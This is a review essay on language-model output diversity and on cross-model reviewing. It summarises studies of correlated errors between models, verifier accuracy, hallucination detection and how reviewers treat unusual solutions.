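The 1,250 responses to the request "Write a metaphor about time" formed two visible clusters, the larger around the idea that time is a river and the smaller around the idea that time is a weaver. Different models sometimes used identical wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advertisement with "Elevate your iPhone with our," and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page.

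When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its responses was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs of responses to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this is not a fair baseline, since any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles an advertisement. A comparison with 50 people answering the same request would show how much of the similarity is specific to models.

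This result seems less encouraging for using a second model than the ModeBench mixtures do, but the two measures can give different results for the same pair of answers. Two colorings of one graph are different modes, yet their text is nearly identical. Two poems could share the river metaphor but differ in the qualities that make a poem good. The study also doesn't establish what causes the overlap, which could come from shared training data or from training on text that other models wrote.

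All of these tests sample what a model does by default, which may be narrower than what it can do. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured the two separately. They trained models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, and asked for answers with and without an instruction to take a particular side. Models trained on fixed examples chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions very early in training, but their ability to take the other side when asked declined more gradually. This ability declined mostly because the models stopped recognizing which answer expressed the other view. Some extra training on recognition alone restored much of the ability while largely preserving the default.

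The study concerns values, so it is only weak evidence about problem-solving. A model that gives the same coloring 500 times might still produce another if asked for one that differs from the first, but repeating the original prompt cannot show whether it would.

### Insight and routine search

Han and colleagues, who supplied the six-digit puzzle, examined how models reach their solutions, which can show whether a solution is clever in a way that counting solutions cannot. They gave seven models 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers from a puzzle website and had OpenAI's o3 classify each solution. A brute-force solution tries possibilities one after another, often by running code or doing more arithmetic than a person could. A creative solution uses an insight to make the problem smaller.

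Every model solved a sizable share of the puzzles without brute force, but also used brute force on some puzzles whose human solution did not need it. The stronger models did so less often. A prompt that asked for rigorous reasoning and discouraged guessing somewhat reduced this use of brute force, and adding a hint reduced it further. The hints raised o3's accuracy on the mathematical puzzles from 80 percent to at most 83 percent.

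To find out whether models used brute force by preference or as a last resort, the researchers checked whether each model could accurately summarize the human solution. Models used brute force more often on puzzles where they could not. This suggests that the insight was often beyond them, rather than simply neglected. If so, telling a model to be creative would achieve little.

The classification has two weaknesses. First, o3 was one of the models tested and also judged which solutions counted as brute force. Second, the label describes how a solution works but doesn't show whether the idea was new to the model. The model may have read a short, elegant solution before, and an exhaustive search can be the sensible choice when there are only a few cases.

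### Whether training adds solutions or removes them

The most contested experiments concern problems that a model solves only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training that rewarded correct answers, giving each model many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each problem in one mathematics set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version did.

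Lucky guesses could explain such a result, since only the final answer was scored. The researchers therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern also held in programming, where lucky guesses are nearly impossible because the code must pass a set of tests. They also found that the base models already assigned substantial probability to the reasoning that the trained models wrote. They concluded that training made existing solutions more frequent, but added no new ones and lost some.

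Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. They tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable.

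The researchers attribute this to spending most of the training effort on problems that don't need it. Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight attempts. If its true success rate is 1/8, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem cannot add to the number of problems the model can solve, but it can still narrow the range of its answers. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, coverage at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

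However, failing 256 times does not prove that a problem was out of reach. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing all 256, so some of the "new" solutions may be old ones that became more common. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks with every step, so making familiar steps more reliable can let a model solve new problems. If a solution has 50 steps and each succeeds 80 percent of the time, the model completes it about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95 percent per step, it does so about once in 13. The distinction between new solutions and more common ones therefore matters less, because a model can in practice solve a new problem without learning a new kind of step.

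*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that some researchers expect longer training to find new solutions, provided the training is long enough and includes unfamiliar tasks. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, longer training alone did not help. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, single-attempt accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. In one ModeBench experiment, training 50 percent longer also failed to improve accuracy, and it left the model close to a single solution mode.

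Training does not always reduce coverage. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that coverage at 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent on grade-school problems for a model with about a billion parameters. They think that training only made the model produce its best existing reasoning first. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the loss occurs on problems the base model solves unreliably, which are rare in easy tests. d'Aliberti and colleagues reduced the loss by adding replay. On one set of competition problems, coverage at 32 attempts fell from 87.5 to 76.7 percent under a standard algorithm, but only to 85.0 percent with replay.

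The survey concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do and may add new behavior near the edge of its competence. This conclusion fits these results better than either extreme. Coverage alone does not measure creativity, because a problem counts as solved whether the model found an elegant proof or used a routine calculation.

### Dropped ideas and missed rules

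These measures barely detect underthinking, which is dropping a promising line too early. Suppose a model thinks of the right approach in 80 percent of its attempts and would complete it 70 percent of the time if it continued, but drops it half the time. Its success rate is then 28 percent instead of 56. With eight attempts, it still has a 93 percent chance of solving the problem at least once, so its coverage is high. A measure of variety might even give the model a higher score for trying so many approaches.

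The habit of dropping ideas is visible only in the model's written reasoning. A second model that reads all of the reasoning could return to a dropped idea, but one that sees only the final answer could not. Solutions the model never considered do not appear in the reasoning.

A model that reasons step by step can also fail by fixing on the wrong idea. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues asked models to infer the rules of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games from short records of play. Some rules were standard and others were invented, such as a rule that five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. Most models identified more than 90 percent of the standard rules. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 inferred one invented chess rule 55 to 65 percent of the time, while the corresponding reasoning models did so less than 25 percent of the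 time.

In the poker example, GPT-4o identified the prime numbers, but o3 reasoned for more than two and a half minutes and concluded that hands with fewer duplicate cards win. Limiting o3's output and instructing it on how to divide up the task led it to the prime-number rule.

The paired models differ in more than reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. The DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models were versions with 32 billion parameters, much smaller than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o and o3 are the fairest pair to compare. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

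Jin and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each step moves the current belief m toward the truth y:

m_k = m_(k−1) + γ_k × [α_k × (y − m_(k−1)) + ε_k]

The weight γ sets how far a step moves the belief, α is how relevant the step's question is, and ε is random error. A step with a negative α pushes the belief away from the truth. The paper derives a U-shaped curve, in which more steps first reduce the expected error and then increase it. However, if every step has the same weight and the same average quality, the expected error in the equation only falls or only rises. The U shape needs steps that change as the reasoning goes on, for instance by becoming less relevant. The formula therefore describes a way that long reasoning could go wrong, but it does not establish that every task has a length beyond which more reasoning hurts.

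## Experiments with a different model as reviewer

A second model may have information the first one lacks, or approach a problem differently, so it should catch some errors that a self-check misses. How many it catches depends on which model is the reviewer, how closely its errors match the first model's, and whether it can look anything up.

### What a change of reviewer gains

Lu and colleagues, who defined the verifier gain, compared three kinds of reviewer: the model that wrote the answer, other models from the same family, and models from other families. They tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, covering areas such as school mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Each reviewer received the problem and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect."

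Self-checking produced the smallest gains, reviewers from the same family did somewhat better, and reviewers from other families did best. Self-checking gained almost nothing for the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. The verifier gain predicts what unlimited resampling would achieve, so the researchers tested it by actually resampling, with up to ten attempts per problem, on all 144 pairings of 12 smaller models. The predicted gains tracked the real ones, more closely after ten attempts than after three.

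"Family" is a loose label here. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from one company, and the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning from its own model. Some "cross-family" pairs therefore share much of their early training. A second analysis uses the textual similarity of two models' solutions instead of the family label. As similarity rose, the reviewer accepted more wrong answers and the gain from cross-family review fell. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

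More accurate models accepted wrong answers from themselves and their own family more often, but accepted slightly fewer from other families. After post-training for reasoning, Qwen models also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checking, but they became more useful for checking other families' answers.

Lu and colleagues suspect that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves while solving. Any error left in a finished answer would then have been missed once by the same model, which would probably miss it again. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check," and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation is plausible, but a phrase like "wait" doesn't show that a useful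 check followed, and the comparison covers only four model families.

Some of the pattern is arithmetic, because a reviewer gains more when there are more errors to remove. A reviewer that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones raises accuracy among accepted answers by 27 points for a model that is right 40 percent of the time, but by only 6 points for one that is right 90 percent of the time. A strong model reviewing other families mostly gets weaker models' answers, so its gains would be larger even if its judgment were no better. That can't explain why strong models accept a larger *share* of their own wrong answers, so a real bias remains.

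Gains also varied by type of task. They were highest in mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. In the paper's sample puzzle, all six clauses contain the variable d, so a reviewer can quickly confirm any answer that sets d to true. Gains were lower for factual and specialist questions, where the reviewer needs much the same knowledge as the author, and for matrix multiplication, where checking usually means repeating the calculation.

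All these models came out between mid-2024 and spring 2025, and none is close to the current frontier. The trend suggests that today's models would gain even less from checking themselves, but the study can't confirm this.

### How often different models make the same mistake

As described earlier, Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. This happened 60 percent of the time among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. However, two unrelated students would also tend to agree more often than random choice, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

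Higher accuracy and a shared origin both increased the overlap, but their relative effects differed between the leaderboards. On Helm, the fitted model implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two average models, while a shared developer adds only 2.2 points. On the second leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared developer 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6. Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

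Forecasting errors are also highly correlated across models, but this result is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). These errors had a mean correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models.

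Both errors in a pair subtract the same outcome, and this alone produces a high correlation. Suppose that half the events happen, and two models give random forecasts that have nothing to do with the events or with each other. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation between the errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25²) = 0.8

The first 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes, so two unrelated forecasters with no skill would score slightly higher than these three models did. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes," by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

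*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) largely deals with this problem in a test of rough numerical estimates. The errors of 15 small models still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after the part that varies with the size of the true answer was removed. Pairs of models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other pairs. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's usual error, so averaging them would remove the scatter but leave the error that the models share.

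GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, as do many of the models on the two leaderboards, but newer models also share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of tasks, errors correlated at 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Choosing a reviewer from a different company therefore reduces the overlap in errors only slightly. If two models each err 10 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.53 means that the second is also wrong on 58 percent of the first one's errors. A correlation of 0.46 lowers that to 51 percent, whereas independent errors would lower it to 10 percent.

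Which second model is used can matter more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The correlation between two models averaged 0.39 but ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

Multiple-choice tests may also hide shared failures, because a model can guess the right answer. Chen gave a pool of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. At least one model answered each question correctly when given options, but all of them failed the same 10 questions without options.

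These studies compare the answers that models write, but a reviewer has to judge answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closer by having two models judge the same claims and counting how often both accept a false one. They tested 15 open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. To compare model families, they used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each verdict from the model's internal activity rather than from its stated answer.

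Models' errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them, but this difference hardly changed how often both models in a pair accepted a false claim. Same-family pairs did so for 9.8 percent of false claims and mixed pairs for 8.9 percent. With a second kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, largely because some models were much more accurate than others. On average, the second model rejected about 40 percent of the false claims that the more accurate model accepted.

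This seems to conflict with the benefit that Lu and colleagues found. One likely reason is that neither model in the newer study had written the claims, so there was no bias toward familiar reasoning to avoid. A reviewer from another family may help mainly because it isn't biased toward the writing model's style, and much less because it has different factual knowledge. If so, it would help more with flawed solutions than with invented dates.

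Two models can also expose some of their shared errors without outside information. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that both models accepted when asked directly for a yes-or-no verdict. It misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

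### Weak reviewers and strong authors

A reviewer may also be too weak to follow the answer it judges. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level mathematics problems. Most of the problems were open-ended, so a reviewer couldn't just compare a final number. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and marked 780 of them wrong, including steps that lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

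The researchers then had 29 models judge the solutions. The published scores for single steps imply the following rates for five of them:

| Reviewer | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% |

Before any review, 58 percent of the steps were right. Among the steps that GPT-4.1 accepted, 61 percent were right, so its approval was almost no evidence that a step was right. Among those that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 85 percent were right. GPT-5 had the best overall score. Size was a poor predictor of how well a model reviewed, since gpt-oss-20B, a small reasoning model, caught far more mistakes than the much larger Llama model. The ranking roughly followed how well the models solve such problems themselves.

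The weaker reviewers often accepted arguments with gaps. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The human grader objected, but the reviewing model, Seed-OSS-36B, passed the step without mentioning the gap. The error could be found from the text alone, so a different model can fail even at a purely analytical check.

GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all caught Claude's errors most easily, and Claude was the weakest of the three authors. GPT-5 and Gemini both caught the smallest share of Gemini's errors, so GPT-5 did better on its own errors than on Gemini's. Reviewing another model's work is therefore not always easier than reviewing one's own, because a strong author's remaining errors may be hard for any model to spot.

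More reasoning per verdict helped. On a 100-point scale that measures both catching errors and accepting correct steps, gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Taking the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues also found that the share of their own steps that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude judged correctly was usually larger than the share they had written correctly. Accepting every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models did catch some of their own errors.

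*Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, a much smaller study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives examples of both reviewing errors. Three reasoning models each attempted 15 competition problems and checked one another's solutions, which gave 45 attempts and 90 checks. Of the 11 attempts that failed, eight had a sound approach but ran out of space, and two, by different models, reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step. In a separate experiment, a model given more room to reason refuted its own answer but submitted it anyway.

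The checks did not detect the shared invalid reasoning. They also rejected correct answers, including in all three checks of one problem that every model had solved. Some reviewers altered the problem while checking it or brought in material from their training. The study found only two shared logical errors, enough to show that such failures happen but too few to estimate well how common they are. Its 95 percent interval for their share of all errors runs from 2 to 52 percent.

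### Finding fabrications by comparing models

Results are better when the second model answers the question independently and a program compares the answers. Semantic entropy, described earlier, uses disagreement among repeated answers as a sign of fabrication. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to teams of models.

If a model gives the same invented birthday in all 40 samples, the entropy is 0. If a second model supplies 20 of those samples and always gives a different date, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the answer looks suspect. If it gives the same invented date, the entropy stays at 0.

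The researchers built teams from 15 models and tested them on 11 tasks, always with about 40 answers per question. They focused on 586 teams whose members were strong and similarly capable. In 92 percent of these teams, the combined entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than the team's best member could with the same number of samples. The average improvement over the best member was 1.8 percent. Every team outperformed its median member, by 5.6 percent on average. The comparison with the median member is closer to ordinary use, because people rarely know in advance which model will be best for their questions.

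Teams of stronger models improved more reliably. Till and colleagues suggest that a weak model guesses at random when it doesn't know, so its answers disagree with each other, while a strong model guesses consistently, so only another model can contradict it. When the researchers required members to be strong but not necessarily similar, 81 percent of 1,580 teams still beat their best member at detection.

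The 586 teams all come from the same 15 models, so they overlap heavily and amount to far fewer than 586 independent tests. Most tasks were also multiple choice, where "hallucination" means any wrong answer. The results do not show how well a team would catch an invented dissertation in a paragraph of text.

A second model can flag a possible error without writing its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), the second model reads the first model's answer and assigns a probability to each token. A low average probability suggests that the answer may be wrong. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this signal identified errors better than the first model's own uncertainty in 12 of 15 model pairs. The method could also flag a correct but unusual answer.

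Finch-Zk, described in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025), applies the comparison to parts of a long answer. Several models respond to differently worded versions of the prompt. A judge model uses their responses to find inaccurate passages in the original answer, and another model rewrites only those passages. This is useful when an answer contains one false date among many correct statements, because a check of the whole answer might accept or reject all of it.

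Other models can help detect a fabrication without supplying the correct answer. If they all give different birthdays, the disagreement reveals that the first model made its date up, but the rewriting model still doesn't have the right one. Correction works only if one of the models produces the right answer and the system can identify which one, or if the system can look the answer up.

### Reviewers with external checks

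In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested what a reviewer gains from looking references up. Their benchmark mixes genuine references to machine learning papers with invented or altered ones, such as a real title with the wrong authors. They gave GPT-5.1 the same 1,119 references under several arrangements, two of which paired it with their own program for comparing references with databases.

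| Arrangement | False references caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 uses only its own knowledge | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 may make up to five database searches | 97% | 48% |
| GPT-5.1 reads the program's result for every reference | 84% | 14% |
| The program decides first, and GPT-5.1 judges only the uncertain cases | 97% | 4% |

With access to databases, the model caught most of the false references it had missed before, but it also wrongly flagged more genuine ones. It tended to reject a reference as soon as one search found no match, even though the paper may be missing from that database.

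The false alarms matter most when fabrications are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 references are fabricated. At these rates, GPT-5.1 alone would flag about 8 of them, along with 407 genuine references. With database searches, it would flag nearly all 10, along with 473 genuine ones. In the last arrangement, it would flag nearly all 10 but only 39 genuine ones, few enough for a person to check by hand.

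That last result is probably optimistic because the researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark, and they present the result as an upper bound. The program alone caught 82 percent of false references and flagged 5 percent of genuine ones, so the low rate of false alarms was mostly due to the program.

The choice of reviewer also made a large difference. Without searching, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 percent of false references and flagged 15 percent of genuine ones. Most of the genuine references were to papers from well-known conferences between 2021 and 2023, which a model may well have seen in training. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found that most models flagged too many papers published after their training data ended. A reviewer that relies only on its own knowledge can easily mistake a new paper for a fabricated one.

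An external check can also be wrong, and reviewers don't examine all of its claims equally. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to find security flaws in 916 pairs of program functions, each with a flawed version and its repaired version. Some models also received notes from static analysis, which inspects code without running it. True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

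The researchers then gave the models invented notes. False assurances that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. They had the code in both cases, so they could have tested the assurances the same way.

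Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. It worked better to have the model first check each note against the code in a separate step, then judge the function with the refuted notes marked. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

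## Experiments on reviewers facing unusual solutions and ideas

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a reviewer's overall rate of false rejection can hide the loss of unusual correct answers. Two groups of experiments bear on whether reviewers do reject such answers. The first measures how many correct solutions a reviewer rejects while filtering out wrong ones. The second asks models to judge how original an idea is, which is separate from whether it is correct, since an original proof can still be wrong.

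### Losing as few correct solutions as possible

When a model attempts a hard problem many times, only a few attempts may be right, and a person has to read everything the reviewer accepts. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, argue that accuracy is a poor goal here, because a reviewer that rejects everything would be correct nearly every time. They propose a one-sided goal, which is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting at most a set share of the valid ones, such as 5 percent. In the earlier notation, a 5 percent limit means that a must be at least 0.95, and b should be as low as possible.

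The number of accepted solutions an expert reads for each right one is 1 divided by the share of accepted solutions that are right, so lowering b saves expert time.

Choosing a stricter or more lenient threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, Nie and colleagues separate the search for errors from the judgment of them. They expected that finding an error in a long proof would be harder than deciding whether one particular objection is sound. Their method works as follows:

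1. An error proposer reads the solution and lists possible errors. The model then cuts the solution in two, and usually cuts each half in two again. The proposer searches every part separately, with the full text still in view.
2. An error validator receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution, and it does this 16 times per error.
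3. The solution's score is the largest share of "serious" verdicts that any one proposed error received. The method rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

Most of the experiments used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model by current standards, to imitate a reviewer facing problems too hard for it. The Putnam100 test set combines official solutions from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, with incorrect solutions by frontier models. The other test sets are Hard2Verify, described earlier, and FirstProof-Eval, which contains research-level problems. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method filtered out while rejecting at most 5 percent of the valid ones.

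| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single judgment | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Voting over 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Proposing and validating errors | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| The same, with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A single judgment scored zero on those two sets because it rejected more than 5 percent of the valid solutions, and the scoring treats any method that exceeds this limit as if it accepted everything. The zeros therefore do not mean that it caught no errors. Rejecting a solution when any of 16 judgments rejects it turned away more than 10 percent of the valid solutions on both sets. Drawing more votes did not close the gap either, because the gains from voting leveled off after a few dozen judgments.

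If one attempt in 20 is correct, a person with no filter would read 20 solutions for each correct one. If each method loses exactly 5 percent of the correct solutions, then at the Putnam100 rates the person would read about 13 after voting, 7 with the new method and 3 with the trained validator.

These rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same valid solutions they then scored. The 70.4 percent figure also varied by about 14 points between repeated draws of the verdicts. When the researchers allowed no valid solutions to be lost, the untrained method filtered out nothing on Putnam100, because at least one official solution always scored as badly as the worst invalid ones. Training the validator to tell serious errors from false alarms raised the share filtered out from 0 to 85.8 percent. However, some training problems came from the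 same competition, and the gain on the research-level set was much smaller.

Even if the reviewer wrongly rejects at most 5 percent of valid solutions, those could be mostly the unusual ones. The design may make this less likely, because the validator has to confirm a specific error, not just an unfamiliar approach. But the valid solutions on Putnam100 are the official ones, so that test can't show how the method treats unconventional proofs.

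### Use on research mathematics

Nie and colleagues also applied the method, using frontier models, to 11 OpenAI preprints that each claim to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions held up after revision. In a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years, the method found a mistake that the human authors and 12 rounds of review by other AI models had missed.

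In a second use, the method reviewed proofs while another system wrote them. Together, the two systems proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects number theory with geometry. The reviewer accepted the final proofs without using a formal proof checker, and experts then confirmed them.

The proofs of open statements are the best evidence that a model reviewer can accept new mathematics, because they are new by definition, although their methods may be conventional. These successes don't show how often the reviewer rejects sound attempts, since nobody knows how many it turned down.

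### Tests that reject valid solutions

For programming and office tasks, the reviewer can be a program that tests the result. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write such programs for 222 tasks, such as repairing a software bug or canceling a booking. The models saw only what someone doing the task would see. The researchers then ran each program on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions hidden from the models.

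Most of the programs were too strict. Depending on the model that wrote them, they accepted 21 to 70 percent of the valid solutions and rejected 79 to 96 percent of the invalid ones. The programs by GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, accepted 67 percent and rejected 95 percent.

The valid solutions were reference answers, cosmetic variants of them, or real alternatives that used a different implementation or route. Across all 19 models, the programs accepted 54 percent of the reference answers, 55 percent of the cosmetic variants and 50 percent of the real alternatives. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 69, 68 and 57 percent. The three groups contain different mixes of tasks, and average acceptance ranged from 79 percent on the easiest type of task to 28 percent on the hardest. The mix alone could produce a gap of this size, so these figures don't establish a penalty for doing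 things differently.

In the records of nine models, 88 to 96 percent of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task, valid or not. For example, one program for a banking task left a harmless lookup off its list of permitted operations. The task allowed the lookup and all nine valid solutions used it, so the program rejected them all.

A program might reject every solution in the test but still accept the one its author had in mind. In one software repair, GPT-6 Astra's program rejected any change to files with a certain name, although the task contained no such rule. It therefore rejected the reference repair and its three variants, which all changed such a file. The model had tested the program on its own repair, which changed a different file and passed. Yin and colleagues call this "confirmatory self-testing." The model's usual solution had in effect become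 a requirement, which is how conservative reasoning could lead to false rejection. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because only a solution the model had not thought of could do so. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases do not show how common the mechanism is.

### Answers in an unexpected form

Automatic checkers used in training have the same problem on a larger scale. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such checkers and found that the kind of error depends on what a checker tests and who built it. Three examples show how widely the error rates vary when nobody is trying to fool the checker:

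| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare final answers, on the MATH-500 test | 10.4% | 0% |
| A language model, on the same test | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% |

The last row comes from different problems, and the wrong answers there were altered versions of right ones, so it isn't strictly comparable.

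When a rule-based checker rejects a correct answer as unusual, often only the form is unusual. A program that compares text may treat "0.5" as wrong when the answer key has "1/2." One audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5 percent were correct, and that most of these differed from the key in language, formatting or notation. On general science questions, where answers come in more forms than in mathematics, rule-based checkers rejected 42 to 65 percent of correct answers. A model trained with such a checker gets no reward for the correct answers that the checker rejects.

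Another result in the survey is more relevant to unusual ideas. A model that reviewed solutions without an answer key rejected 0.6 percent of the correct ones on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0 percent on the hardest quarter. If a model solves a hard problem once in 20 attempts and the reviewer rejects half of its correct solutions, the model needs 40 attempts on average to get one correct solution accepted.

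Hard problems may well need unusual methods more often, but their solutions also tend to be longer and harder to follow. When stronger models wrote the solutions, the share of wrong answers the same reviewer rejected fell from 68 to 17 percent. A reviewer that rejects good work on hard problems and accepts bad work from strong models may lack the skill to judge the solutions, rather than be biased against unusual methods.

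### The missing comparison

None of these studies directly tests whether reviewers reject correct but unconventional solutions more often than correct conventional ones. Such a test would need several correct solutions to each problem. Experts would confirm that each solution is correct and classify its method as common or rare, and researchers would then compare how often reviewers reject each kind.

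Parts of this test already exist. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) sampled four solutions per problem from each model, had a model check them, and grouped those that passed by technique. Correct proofs that the checker wrongly rejected were therefore left out of the comparison. In the babysitter problem described earlier, the one correct answer that the reviewer rejected was also the one that used a different method, but this is only one example.

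The test would also need about 430 conventional and 430 unconventional correct solutions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between false rejection rates of 5 and 10 percent. Collecting that many unconventional solutions is hard, partly because models rarely write them.

### Judges that avoid extreme scores

There is much more evidence on whether models recognize originality in research ideas. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. The benchmark includes only papers whose reviewers largely agreed about novelty, with their ratings converted to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). Seven models rated the 277 test ideas, given summaries of related work for comparison.

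The models mostly answered 3 or 4. None of the seven gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas that humans rated 1, and five of them, including GPT-5 and o3, didn't give a 5 to any of the 34 ideas that humans rated 5. On average, the models' ratings differed from the human ratings by 0.93 to 1.04 points. Rating every idea 3 would have reduced the average difference to 0.86 points.

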